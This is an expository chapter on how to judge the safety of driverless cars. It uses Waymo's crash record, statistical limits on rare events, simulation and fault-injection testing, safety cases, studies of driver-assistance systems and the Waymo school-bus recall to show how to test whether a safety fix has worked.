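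### Injuries come sooner

Injuries are much more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock use a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and a fleet could show that it matches this rate by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury. No large fleet will go that far without one, but after a few tens of millions of miles it will have had enough injury crashes to estimate its injury rate.

A low injury rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate, because the ratio between them can change. On the city streets where Waymo operates, human drivers would have about 377 injury crashes per 100 million miles. If about one person dies over that distance, as in the country as a whole, there is roughly one death for every 370 injury crashes. Suppose a driverless fleet has only 67 injury crashes over the same distance, but one in 50 is fatal because the fleet's typical error is to fail to detect a pedestrian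 and hit them at full speed. The fleet would have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers but cause more deaths, about 1.3 per 100 million miles.

Serious injuries help to fill this gap because they are more common than deaths. A fleet that hit people at full speed would soon cause many of them.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo has the largest public record of driverless driving, covering 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. The table compares its crash counts with Waymo's estimates for average human drivers over the same distance in the same places. The first three rows are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

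| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |
| Injury, between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |
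| Injury, single vehicle | 72 | 2 |

There were three serious crashes, 95 percent fewer than the 58 estimated for human drivers. Chance could have played some part in a count that small, and the usual 95 percent interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8. If the human estimate is right, the true reduction would still be between about 85 and 99 percent.

Waymo's injury crashes have also been less severe than those of human drivers. About one in 61 caused a serious injury or death, compared with one in 18 for human drivers, so there is no sign so far that Waymo's rare errors are unusually deadly.

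The improvement is smallest for rear-end crashes. These make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes and include some in which a human driver hit the robotaxi from behind. A driverless car can't prevent all of those, though it can avoid braking needlessly. The evidence is also weak for head-on crashes. Airbags went off in nine of them, when human drivers would have had 13 such crashes, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

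Waymo's death rate is still uncertain. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a Tucson news report, federal crash reports from June 2025 to May 2026 include one death. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell, and another car then hit the rider and drove off. This death should count even though the robotaxi apparently did nothing wrong, because the human figures also include crashes in which the driver was blameless. The reports cover only one year of Waymo's driving, so they don't give the number of deaths over the whole 271.3 million miles. Even if nobody had died over that distance, the upper limit on the death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, above the national rate of 1.02. One death would raise the limit to 1.75, and two would raise it to 2.32. Waymo says that it hasn't driven far enough to reach a statistically significant result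 on deaths.

The comparison also covers only ordinary streets, because Waymo has driven too little on motorways to include them. The 271 million miles therefore provide almost no evidence of how its cars, travelling at 30 metres per second, would handle the unlit car stopped in the lane.

### How Waymo built the human baseline

Crash counts are hard to compare fairly because robotaxi companies have to report every scrape. About 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions changed the speed of the vehicles involved by less than 1 mph, and few people would call the police about a collision that minor. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags. It takes its data on human drivers from police records in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding motorways.

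It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles crashes at the same rate as those drivers, but would look twice as bad if compared with one crash in 200 miles.

It then adjusts for location. Suppose quiet districts have one crash per million miles and busy ones have five. If people do 80 percent of their driving in quiet districts, the city average is 1.8. Robotaxis that do 80 percent of their driving in busy districts should be compared with 4.2. The adjustment is sensible but can have a large effect. In San Francisco, the human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles, against 1.95 in Phoenix. The San Francisco benchmark was 7.47 in an earlier version of the comparison, which Waymo published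 with data to December 2025, so it fell by a tenth in one update.

Finally, Waymo raises the injury-crash figures for human drivers because NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent, instead of 82. Waymo does not make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons may slightly understate its advantage.

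### Is the comparison fair?

Much of the criticism is that Waymo compares its software with the average human driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or on the phone. British and UN rules set a higher standard, that of a careful and competent driver. Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect on the roads as they are. It also compares its software with a hypothetical sober, attentive driver, but only in its own pre-release testing, since nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. The objection is right in principle but doesn't overturn the result. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes as average drivers, Waymo would still have 64 percent fewer than careful drivers.

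Waymo's cars are also newer than most, but their age explains very little of the difference in injury claims. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo describes on the same page, found 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than for drivers of recent models.

Waymo also chooses where and when its cars drive. Analysts object that they run only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Waymo also paused its San Francisco service before a storm in November, while people kept driving, and none of its five cities gets much snow. The location adjustment corrects for part of this, but Waymo has no data to adjust for the time of day. Human crash rates are higher late at night, so the comparison could make Waymo look less safe than it is if its cars do an unusually large share of their driving then. Easier conditions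 are unlikely to explain a fivefold difference in injuries, but they are a good reason not to apply the figure to a snowy city or a motorway.

Robotaxis drive empty between rides, with no passengers to injure, which lowers their injury count. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with airbag deployments are down by the same 82 percent.

Waymo also analyzes its own safety record, but its crash data come from reports that federal rules require it to file, and anyone can download them and repeat the analysis. IIHS, the insurers' research group, did its own analysis, covering about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers read the federal reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that only 22 percent of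 736 crashes qualified. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that, on that basis, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81 percent lower than that of human drivers, almost exactly the figure from Waymo's own analysis.

For all reportable crashes, Waymo's rate was 76 percent below the comparison rate in Phoenix, 35 percent below it in San Francisco, and 4 percent above it in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's advantage is therefore smaller and less consistent for minor crashes than for injuries.

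IIHS still had to use Waymo's own mileage, but only a very large error there would matter. If Waymo had overstated its miles by 10 percent, the true reduction would be 80 percent instead of 82. Missing police reports are a more serious weakness. If Waymo can't get the police report on a crash in time, it marks the severity as "unknown" and leaves the crash out of the serious-injury count. Five more crashes in that count would lower the reduction from 95 to 86 percent.

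Crash figures leave out some harm. Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data don't count untouched vehicles either. If a robotaxi stops suddenly and the two cars behind it hit only each other, the crash isn't counted against the robotaxi. Crash rates also leave out delays, such as an ambulance spending 40 minutes behind a stalled car.

Overall, there is strong evidence that Waymo's service causes far fewer injuries on city streets than human drivers do. This evidence applies only to Waymo, and to its service as a whole, including the remote staff who respond to requests from the cars. Competitors don't have to publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a comparable injury rate for Tesla or Zoox.

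### Tests that don't wait for crashes

A new company hasn't driven 271 million miles, and it can't responsibly do so by putting an untested car on the road. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't simply "drive their way to safety" and need other methods too. Four such methods are in common use.

**Simulation** lets developers repeat a rare event as often as they like. Suppose a car meets an unlit, stationary vehicle once in a million miles. If the software gets through 30,000 varied simulated encounters without a crash, its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 encounters by the rule of three, so this kind of crash should happen less than once in 10 billion miles. Showing the same thing on real roads would take 30 billion miles of driving without such a crash.

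The calculation is only as reliable as the simulator. Suppose 1 percent of real stationary vehicles have some feature that the simulator never reproduces, such as a reflective load on the back, and the car hits half of those. The true failure rate is then at least 1 in 200, fifty times the supposed limit, and running more simulated encounters would never reveal it. The National Academies call this difference between simulated data and what the car meets on the road "sim-to-real shift".

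Developers can also use simulation to rerun real crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the trouble, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. The second result is more impressive, because replacing a speeding or drunk driver naturally prevents crashes caused by speeding or drinking. The study is good evidence that the software avoids human mistakes, but it provides no evidence about the software's own mistakes, because a collection of human crashes doesn't include situations that people handle easily and a learned model gets wrong.

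**Closed-track tests** use the real car, with its sensors, tyres and brakes, and a dummy in place of a pedestrian. They are the best way to check physical claims, such as the stopping distance on a wet road, and whether the simulator got them right. But they are slow, and 60 successful runs in a row only show that the car fails less than about one time in 20.

**Replay** feeds recordings from past drives into new software. The sensor data are real, including the dirt and glare, so replay is excellent for checking that a new network still recognises everything the old one did. It is much less useful for judging driving, because the recording doesn't change when the new software would have driven differently. If the software would have braked at 2 metres per second squared, then after three seconds the car would be 9 metres behind where its cameras recorded the scene, and the other drivers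 in the recording can't react to it. Beyond a few seconds, a developer has to simulate what the sensors would have recorded and how the other drivers would have responded.

In **silent running**, the new software runs in a car that a person or an older version is driving. It receives live sensor data and works out what it would do, but has no control. A manufacturer with a million customers' cars can collect millions of miles this way in a day, at no risk to anyone, and see how often the software would have braked unnecessarily. Disagreements between the software and the driver are an easy way to find unusual cases, although the driver isn't always right.

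During silent running, the driver controls the car, so the software's mistakes don't affect what happens next. If the software would have followed the car ahead too closely, it isn't tested at that distance, because the driver left a longer gap. Errors that build on one another over several seconds are therefore hard to detect until the software controls the car.

### Evidence that shares the model's blind spots

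A model and its tests can share a weakness, just as two sensing channels can. If a test misses an error for the same reason the model makes it, passing the test is little evidence that the model avoids that error.

A common problem is test data that resemble the training data. Suppose a developer cuts its recorded drives into ten-second clips and sets aside every tenth clip for testing. Most test clips then have a neighbour in the training set with the same street, weather and parked cars, so the network may score well by having almost memorised the place. Setting aside whole cities and whole months makes the test much harder. A test set also becomes less informative with repeated use. If engineers fix failures until the software passes all 1,000 scenarios in a set, the perfect score is little evidence that the software will handle a new scenario.

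Learned simulators have a similar problem. Developers increasingly train a generative model on recorded drives to simulate camera images and the behaviour of other road users. This gives far more realistic scenes than hand-built graphics. But if the recordings contain no overturned cars, neither the simulator nor a driving model trained on the same recordings has learned what one looks like. The simulator may leave overturned cars out, or draw them more like ordinary cars, which are easier to detect. A developer can reduce this problem by building some scenes from physical models, or from recordings that neither model has seen, and by checking a sample of the simulator's results on a track.

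### Old miles and new software

Waymo's 271 million miles were driven with many software versions. The company pools them because splitting them by version would leave too few miles in each part, and it points out that safety researchers routinely pool versions of a technology. Pooling is reasonable for judging what the service has achieved so far, but someone about to get into the car wants to know about the version it is running today.

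Most versions will be replaced before they have driven enough miles for anyone to measure their death rate. If a new version runs on the whole fleet for eight weeks, it covers about 32 million miles. Even with no deaths in that time, the upper limit on its death rate is 9.4 per 100 million miles, about nine times the human rate.

Counting injury crashes gives a quicker answer. At Waymo's past rate, 32 million miles should produce about 21 of them. A version twice as dangerous would have about 43, which is too many to attribute to chance. A version 20 percent worse would have about 26, which is too few to distinguish from chance variation.

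Subtracting Waymo's December figures from its June ones gives a rough check on its more recent software. The difference is about 100 million miles and 61 injury crashes, 83 percent fewer than the roughly 358 expected of human drivers and in line with the earlier record. There were no additional serious crashes, against about 20 expected, although the latest crashes are the most likely to be awaiting a police report. So there is no sign that the newer software is less safe.

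How much evidence a company can carry over from an old version depends on what changed. New brake pads don't affect what the car recognises, and a corrected speed limit on one street affects only that street. Retraining a network can change its output for any image, and in an end-to-end system it can change any driving decision. After retraining, the company needs to repeat all its replay and simulation tests and treat the old miles as weaker evidence, a sign of how good its development process is. The National Academies note that most safety rules already require retesting after a change, and often recertification, and they expect updates to learned models to need more of both.

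### A growing fleet changes the traffic

A robotaxi fleet's safety record may not hold as the fleet grows, even with the same software on the same streets. When robotaxis make up 0.1 percent of traffic, only one in a thousand of the vehicles a robotaxi encounters is another robotaxi. At 10 percent, it is one in ten. A small fleet's record therefore includes few meetings between robotaxis, but these become about a hundred times as frequent when the fleet grows tenfold on the same streets. Two cars running the same software may each wait for the other at a junction, or both misjudge the same merge. If one fails to recognise an unusual object, the other would too, whereas a human driver in its place might have swerved.

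People will also change their behaviour. Once drivers and pedestrians learn that a robotaxi always gives way, some will cut in or step out more boldly, and the car's recordings of how people behave will slowly go out of date. There is little direct evidence yet of how large these effects are, but they are a good reason to expand in stages and to compare crash rates between parts of a city where the cars are common and parts where they are rare.

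Cheap robotaxis could also increase total driving. Waymo argues that this would cancel the safety benefit only if overall mileage rose by more than 80 percent, but its own results, which show 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile, imply that about five and a half robotaxi miles could replace each human-driven mile before injuries rose. If people take robotaxis instead of trains, however, those trips replace no human driving, and any crashes are additional.

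### Joining the evidence in a safety case

None of these methods is enough alone, so a developer has to explain how they fit together. One way to do this is with a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for every claim. The National Academies give UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous vehicles, as a good example of this approach. It requires the developer to keep an up-to-date chain of reasoning that covers design decisions, risk assessments, tests and precautions, but it does not set a minimum level of driving performance.

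Suppose a company claims that version 12 of its software will cause fewer serious injuries than careful drivers on the streets of Phoenix, at up to 45 mph. A simple case might run like this:

1. Earlier versions had a serious-injury rate well below that of human drivers on these streets. The evidence is the crash record, with its interval.
2. Version 12 is no worse at recognising anything the earlier versions recognised. The evidence is replay, on drives from months that nobody used in training.
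3. It handles dangerous situations too rare to appear in the record. The evidence is simulation, with track tests to show that the simulator is accurate.
4. When it fails anyway, the car can still stop safely. The evidence is tests in which engineers disable one part at a time.
5. The company will notice if any of this turns out to be wrong. The evidence is its plan for monitoring the cars after release.

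ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024, covers the parts of such an argument that concern learned models. It builds on ISO 26262, which deals with faults, and ISO 21448, which deals with inadequate designs. It explains how to write safety requirements for a model, choose and check its data, and argue that the result meets the requirements. Under the second claim, for example, a reviewer could ask who labelled the recordings and whether they show enough people at night.

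A long safety case can be persuasive even when it is weak. The best check is to list what each piece of evidence depends on, as one would for a pair of sensing channels. If the evidence for claims 2, 3 and 4 all comes from one simulator, and there is a 10 percent chance that the simulator is seriously misleading, no number of simulated miles can justify more than 90 percent confidence in the whole case. The company would do better to spend its next month testing the simulator on the track.

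It also helps to state in advance what would refute each claim, such as more than 35 injury crashes in version 12's first 32 million miles. Without such a threshold, engineers who want to release a product can usually find a reason not to count the latest crash.

Waymo rightly relies on a safety case to decide whether a new version is ready, then uses its crash record to test whether that process works. The National Academies' committee wants regulators to require all manufacturers to demonstrate safety before broad use, instead of waiting for investigators to find problems after a crash. It points to aviation, where the American regulator usually gets involved early in a safety system's development, while NHTSA tends to get involved near the end. An independent reviewer who sees the safety case that early can still ask for a different test. After release, new evidence comes mainly from what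 happens to people on the road.

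## Test whether each precaution works, before and after release

A crash record measures the safety of a car as a whole. If a company adds a second sensor, new attention alerts and a lower speed limit in the same year and injuries fall, the drop doesn't show which changes helped, or whether one did harm that the others outweighed. The company has to test each precaution separately, and it can begin some of those tests long before the car carries anyone.

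### A prediction that can fail

A claim about driver monitoring is easier to test if it specifies an amount, a comparison and a date. "Driver monitoring improves safety" is hard to refute because it has none of these. A company could predict that, in the fourth week of use, glances away from the road lasting more than two seconds will be at least 25% less frequent among drivers with its new alerts than among drivers with the old ones, and conclude that the new alerts haven't worked if the reduction is smaller.

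A poor measure can make a failed precaution look successful. Counting escalated warnings would have had this effect in the IIHS trial with borrowed Teslas.

Tests also have to resemble the dangerous situations the precaution is meant for. Ford's Mach-E did well in tests of automatic emergency braking, but the NTSB points out that the American tests with a stopped car were run at no more than 25 mph, and the European ones at no more than about 50. The two fatal BlueCruise crashes happened at 72 and 75 mph. IIHS has since raised its test speed to 43 mph.

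A new federal standard, which most vehicles must meet by September 2029, requires cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, even at night. Between 62 and 90 mph, the brakes only have to activate, so a car that began braking a metre from the obstacle would seem to comply. The NTSB calculates that a car doing 74 mph would hit the obstacle at 39 mph if it began braking about 45 metres away, where a 62 mph car would have to brake to stop in time. Slowing to 39 mph cuts the chance of a serious or fatal injury from about 76 percent to less than 1 percent. Requiring cars to slow by a set amount would therefore be a much better test than requiring the brakes to activate.

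| Precaution | What should change if it works | Suitable test | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second obstacle detector | The car stops even when the main network misses the obstacle | Make the main network report an empty road | One Simplex design stopped in all ten simulated runs |
| Detector of poor visibility | The car slows while it can still see far enough to stop | Thicken artificial fog in steps | In Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed, warnings came late or never |
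| Fallback without remote help | The car clears the junction unaided | Cut, delay or falsify the answers from staff | Some Waymos blocked junctions in San Francisco when answers slowed |
| Attention alerts | Drivers watch the road more, even after a month | Assign alert designs to drivers at random | Small trials show drivers adapting to the alerts |
| Steering that the driver can adjust | Drivers take hold of the wheel sooner | Give the same car both settings | Owners say they would, but the study didn't observe them driving |
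| Automatic emergency braking | The car runs into others less often | Compare cars with and without it | About half as many such crashes |
| Partial automation, if sold as a safety feature | Fewer crashes than with emergency braking alone | Compare crash rates with the system on and off | No convincing evidence of a benefit |
| Waymo's school-bus fix | Fewer violations per encounter | Count both violations and encounters | Violations continued after the recall; Waymo reports no citations since March 2026 |

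### Causing faults on purpose

In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause a fault to see how the system responds. They can spray mud on a lens, knock a sensor one degree out of line or feed false readings into the software. Software tests are cheaper and easier to repeat, but engineers still need a few physical tests to check that simulated mud affects the camera's images as real mud does.

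The car has to notice a fault early enough to stop safely. At 30 metres per second, a driverless car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 90 metres to stop. Engineers can gradually thicken the fog in a test and measure how far away the network still recognises a stopped car when the visibility detector raises its alarm. At 120 metres, the car has a little time to slow down. At 60 metres, the precaution has failed, even though a pass/fail test that only checked whether the alarm went off would count it as a success.

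To test the fallback, engineers should cut the network link at difficult moments, such as while the car is waiting for an answer at a junction. They should test slow answers separately, because a car that handles a dead connection properly may still wait indefinitely on a live one. Wrong answers also need their own test, because remote staff make mistakes. The company also has to simulate the failure across a whole fleet, since a car that can pull over without trouble when alone may be unable to when 50 others need the same parking space.

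Removing one safeguard at a time can give a misleading result. For example, a car with a main network, a geometric lidar detector and a separate emergency brake might hit nothing in 100 track runs at a foam car. If it still hits nothing with only the lidar detector or only the emergency brake turned off, each looks useless. But with both off, it might hit the foam car nine times, because either one alone was enough to prevent those collisions. Engineers therefore need to remove pairs as well. Ten safeguards have 1,024 on-off combinations but only 45 pairs, so testing pairs is manageable. It makes sense to start with those that share a power supply, a sensor or some training data.

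A company can measure how well its tests find errors by planting some on purpose. Suppose an engineer hides 50 errors in the driving software, and the simulator tests find 45 of them along with 18 genuine ones. If the tests find genuine errors as easily as planted ones, they have caught 90 percent of both, and about two genuine errors remain. That estimate is probably too low, because engineers can plant only the kinds of error they think of, and the tests may be worse at finding other kinds. If the tests had found only 20 of the 50 planted errors, the company's earlier clean results would be weak evidence that the software was free of errors.

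The same method works with drivers. In a driving simulator, researchers can have the automation fail to brake for a stopped car, without warning, and count how many volunteers brake in time. As in the takeover experiments, the count probably overstates how many would do so on a real road.

Comparing alert designs requires more drivers than the trials so far have had. If drivers are distracted for an average of 20 percent of driving time, with a standard deviation of 12 points between drivers, a trial needs about 90 drivers in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 15 percent. The two IIHS trials had totals of 29 and 14 drivers, which was enough to show that habits change within a month but too few to show which of two chimes works better.

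### Tests that don't belong in traffic

Other road users haven't agreed to take part in an experiment, so it would be wrong to blind a car's sensors at speed on a public road, to leave a car or a person in its path, or to switch off the only safeguard against a known danger. Researchers also shouldn't secretly disable an alert to see whether the driver notices, or ask people to drink or text while supervising the automation in traffic.

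Tracks with foam cars and dummies can replace the first group of tests, and driving simulators can replace the second. Silent running can show whether new emergency-braking software would brake needlessly. A trained operator on board helps with milder tests but doesn't make a dangerous one acceptable, as the death in Tempe showed. After a driverless shuttle crashed in Las Vegas in 2017, on its first day of testing with passengers, investigators examined how the test had been designed and approved, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*.

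A reasonable rule is that a road test may add a safeguard or compare two that have both passed their tests elsewhere, but may remove one only if something proven covers the same danger. Companies can still learn a good deal under this rule. For example, a carmaker that can't update every car at once could choose at random which cars get the update first, then compare them with the rest. This is harder to defend if the update fixes an urgent danger and the company could have sent it to everyone sooner.

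### What owners say they would do

Some partial automation systems switch off steering support when the driver turns the wheel. Others allow cooperative steering, which keeps the support on while the driver adjusts the car's position in the lane. Cooperative steering should keep drivers more involved, because they can correct the car without losing steering support. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an online survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. The Ford and Nissan systems allow cooperative steering, and the General Motors and Tesla systems don't.

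The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat. In one, the car passed a pickup truck towing a trailer whose wheels touched the lane line. Owners with cooperative steering were 40 percent less likely than the others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. When the truck and trailer had been weaving, they were 48 percent less likely to say so. On an empty road, the two groups gave similar answers about their hands.

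That last result is encouraging because it suggests the cooperative group wasn't simply more cautious all the time. Each group also included one hands-free system and one that requires hands on the wheel, so the comparison is better balanced than it looks. But the survey measured what people said, not how they drive, and drivers who are looking at a phone won't see the truck. It covered only four brands, and Tesla buyers may answer differently from Nissan buyers for reasons unrelated to the steering. The published summary also gives only relative differences, so "40 percent less likely" could mean a fall from 50 percent of owners to 30, or from 5 percent to 3.

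Instead of relying on a survey, a manufacturer could randomly assign cars of the same model to run with or without cooperative steering and record when drivers take hold of the wheel. Both fatal BlueCruise crashes involved a system with cooperative steering, so even if the feature has an effect, drivers still need to watch the road.

### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

The older studies are mainly useful for showing how easily a feature can get credit it doesn't deserve. In 2021 the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, compared insurance claims for differently equipped Nissan Rogues from 2017–19, and did the same for BMWs from 2013–17. According to the summary in IIHS (2024), claims for damage to other people's property were 8 percent lower for Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking, and 13 percent lower for BMWs. Partial automation added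 no significant benefit in either case. But claims don't show what kind of road a crash happened on, so scrapes in car parks could have hidden an improvement on motorways.

Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, looked for that hidden improvement in police reports from 17 states, counting only the kinds of motorway crash that partial automation might prevent. The initial results seemed to show it. Rogues with partial automation ran into the back of other vehicles 26 percent less often and had 25 percent fewer lane-departure crashes than Rogues with emergency braking alone, though both differences were of borderline statistical significance.

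The reductions were even larger, at 43 and 31 percent, on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers seldom use the system and its steering mostly doesn't work. A feature can't prevent crashes while it is off, so something else about these cars or their owners was probably responsible. Headlights may be one cause, since the gap in lane-departure crashes was widest in the dark and Rogues with partial automation more often had the better of two headlight packages.

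Drivers may also have used the system too little for it to explain the whole 26 percent drop in the data. Cicchino cites a trial in which drivers used Volvo's system on 8 to 20 percent of their motorway miles, depending on the version. If Nissan owners used theirs on 20 percent of miles, and those miles were as risky as the rest, a system that prevented every crash while switched on would cut total crashes by only 20 percent.

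By the same arithmetic, a system that prevented three crashes in ten while it was on would cut the total by only 6 percent, too small a drop for this study to detect. The Rogues with partial automation had just 69 lane-departure crashes on motorways. The BMW figures showed no significant difference either way. IIHS is therefore right to call partial automation a convenience feature until better evidence arrives. But the study doesn't show that the benefit is zero, and both systems were early designs.

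### What the August 2026 data add

The best recent data come from *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a study by PARTS, a partnership of American regulators and carmakers. Nine carmakers, not including Tesla, listed the equipment on 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. The researchers matched those lists with police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states.

To test emergency braking, researchers compared cars that had run into the back of another vehicle with cars that had been hit from behind. Emergency braking should make a car less likely to hit the vehicle ahead but have little effect on whether it is hit from behind, so the share of struck cars with emergency braking shows roughly how common it is on the road. On dry roads, 20.6 percent of the striking cars had emergency braking, compared with 38.2 percent of the struck cars. On ice or frost, 30.5 percent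 of the striking cars and 36.0 percent of the struck cars had it.

The study stops at the shares, but a rough estimate of the benefit follows from the ratio of the odds:

1 − (0.206 / 0.794) ÷ (0.382 / 0.618) ≈ 58 percent on dry roads

The same calculation gives about 22 percent on ice and 25 percent on snow or slush. These figures are not adjusted for differences between drivers or cars, and the earlier figure is probably too high, since the partnership's more careful 2025 study found an overall reduction of 49 percent. The difference between surfaces is still large. Slippery roads lengthen stopping distances and winter weather can obscure sensors, so a driver who relies on emergency braking in winter may get less than half of its usual benefit.

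The benefit also seems smaller on curves. For unknown reasons, it shrinks as drivers get older, from 52 percent for those under 25 to 35 percent for those over 75 in the 2025 study.

Some of the newer findings may be due to chance. For emergency braking that detects pedestrians and cyclists, the researchers tested nine factors and found that two mattered, the driver's age and the age of the person hit. Cars with the feature made up 29 percent of those that hit teenagers aged 15 to 19, compared with about 25 percent overall. By chance alone, about one in 19 sets of nine tests would produce a result as strong as the one for victims' ages. That result is best treated as a prediction to test against the next few years of crashes.

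Drivers also can't learn much about partial automation from the study, because it groups lane centring with lane-departure warnings and lane keeping, so it can't isolate what lane centring adds. The researchers knew which equipment a car had when it left the factory, but not whether it was on when the car crashed. This was also the main weakness of the IIHS study, and a larger sample won't fix it until cars record what was switched on.

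### A fix for school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, explains why its robotaxis drove past such buses. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking school buses and other priority vehicles. In September 2025, Waymo widely installed software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that change, some cars that had stopped for a school bus determined that they were blocking it and drove on.

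Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring, on 22 September. Engineers traced the cause in October and installed a correction in stages between 5 and 17 November, and the company filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Waymo believed the changes had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The cars' later record around school buses could show that belief to be wrong.

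The school district in Austin, Texas, could check the fix because its buses carry cameras that film passing cars. In a letter to Waymo, the district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after the company had assured it on 5 November that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, since some cars didn't get it until 17 November.

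Later cases are harder to dismiss. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes one on 19 December. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January. At the old rate, the four or five school weeks since early December would have produced six to eight new violations. There were five, which is consistent both with a fix that did nothing and with one that halved the rate.

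One of the five shows how a fix can work as designed and still not solve the problem. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on 12 January a Waymo stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November correction dealt with cars that moved off to avoid being in the way, so it couldn't prevent a car from moving off because a person had given it the wrong answer. A test with deliberately false answers might have exposed this before any child was near the car.

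Five human drivers passed the same bus, so Waymo may be right that people do worse, but one scene can't establish that. A comparison would need to include how often human drivers pass a bus per encounter.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query", an investigation of whether a recall has worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the remedy was complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

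### How many clean encounters show that a fix worked?

NHTSA's observation doesn't by itself prove that the fix failed. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the remedy, and the period afterwards was much longer, so most incidents could have happened after the remedy even if they became less frequent. Testing the fix requires knowing how often the cars encountered stopped school buses, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo to report for each car.

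If cars used to pass a stopped bus illegally once in 10,000 encounters, about 30,000 encounters in a row without a violation would show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is now lower. This is the same zero-event calculation that applies to deaths. If there is one violation, the test needs about 47,000 encounters in total.

As with deaths, a modest improvement will usually fail this test. If a fix halves the violation rate, there is only a 22 percent chance of seeing no violations in 30,000 encounters. The old rate is also uncertain. If the company calculated it from 19 violations, the true rate could have been as low as 0.6 per 10,000 encounters, and showing an improvement on that would take 50,000 encounters without a violation.

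Education Week (2026) reports that Waymo's safety chief has spoken of "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". If 3,000 a week involve a bus loading children, the company could finish the test in ten weeks. If most involve moving buses and only 300 a week count, the test would take nearly three school years.

"No citations since March" suggests that violations became less frequent, although a further incident on 25 March came under investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Between that date and early November there were about 20 school weeks, in which Austin alone would have seen around 30 violations at the old rate. Not every violation leads to a citation, and Waymo's recall report linked only 12 citations to the fault when the district had already counted 19 violations. But even if only half of the violations had led to citations,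 there would have been about 15.

If the district is still checking its cameras as it did before, something has clearly improved. The improvement may come from changes Waymo made after the recall, or from its cars now avoiding school buses. The December remedy alone looks inadequate.

### When nobody records the failure

All of this depends on detecting violations. If cameras or police catch only one violation in five, then 30,000 encounters with no recorded violation show only that the violation rate is below 1 in 2,000. NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation after a news report of a single incident, and judged from the miles Waymo's cars were driving that earlier incidents were likely.

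National data on crashes with partial automation have the same problem. Carmakers must report serious crashes to NHTSA, but only those they know about. The NTSB found that Tesla filed 2,439 reports from July 2021 to December 2025, about 85 percent of the total. Nine other carmakers filed fewer than ten each, although by 2023 more than half of new cars from major manufacturers could steer themselves within a lane.

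Tesla probably reports more crashes mainly because it learns of more of them, though its cars may also crash more or its drivers may use the automation more. An automatic data link supplied 83 percent of Tesla's reports. Ford filed 35 reports, at most two of which came from such a link, because the data its cars transmit don't include whether an airbag went off. Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when investigators called.

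Reported crash counts depend on how many crashes a carmaker detects, as well as how many occur. If two carmakers each had 200 reportable crashes, and one detected 90 percent of them and the other 10 percent, the first would report 180 and the second 20, so the first would look nine times as dangerous. Better detection can also hide the effect of a fix. If an update halves crashes from 200 to 100 while a new data link raises the share detected from 40 to 80 percent, the carmaker will report 80 crashes both before and after the update.

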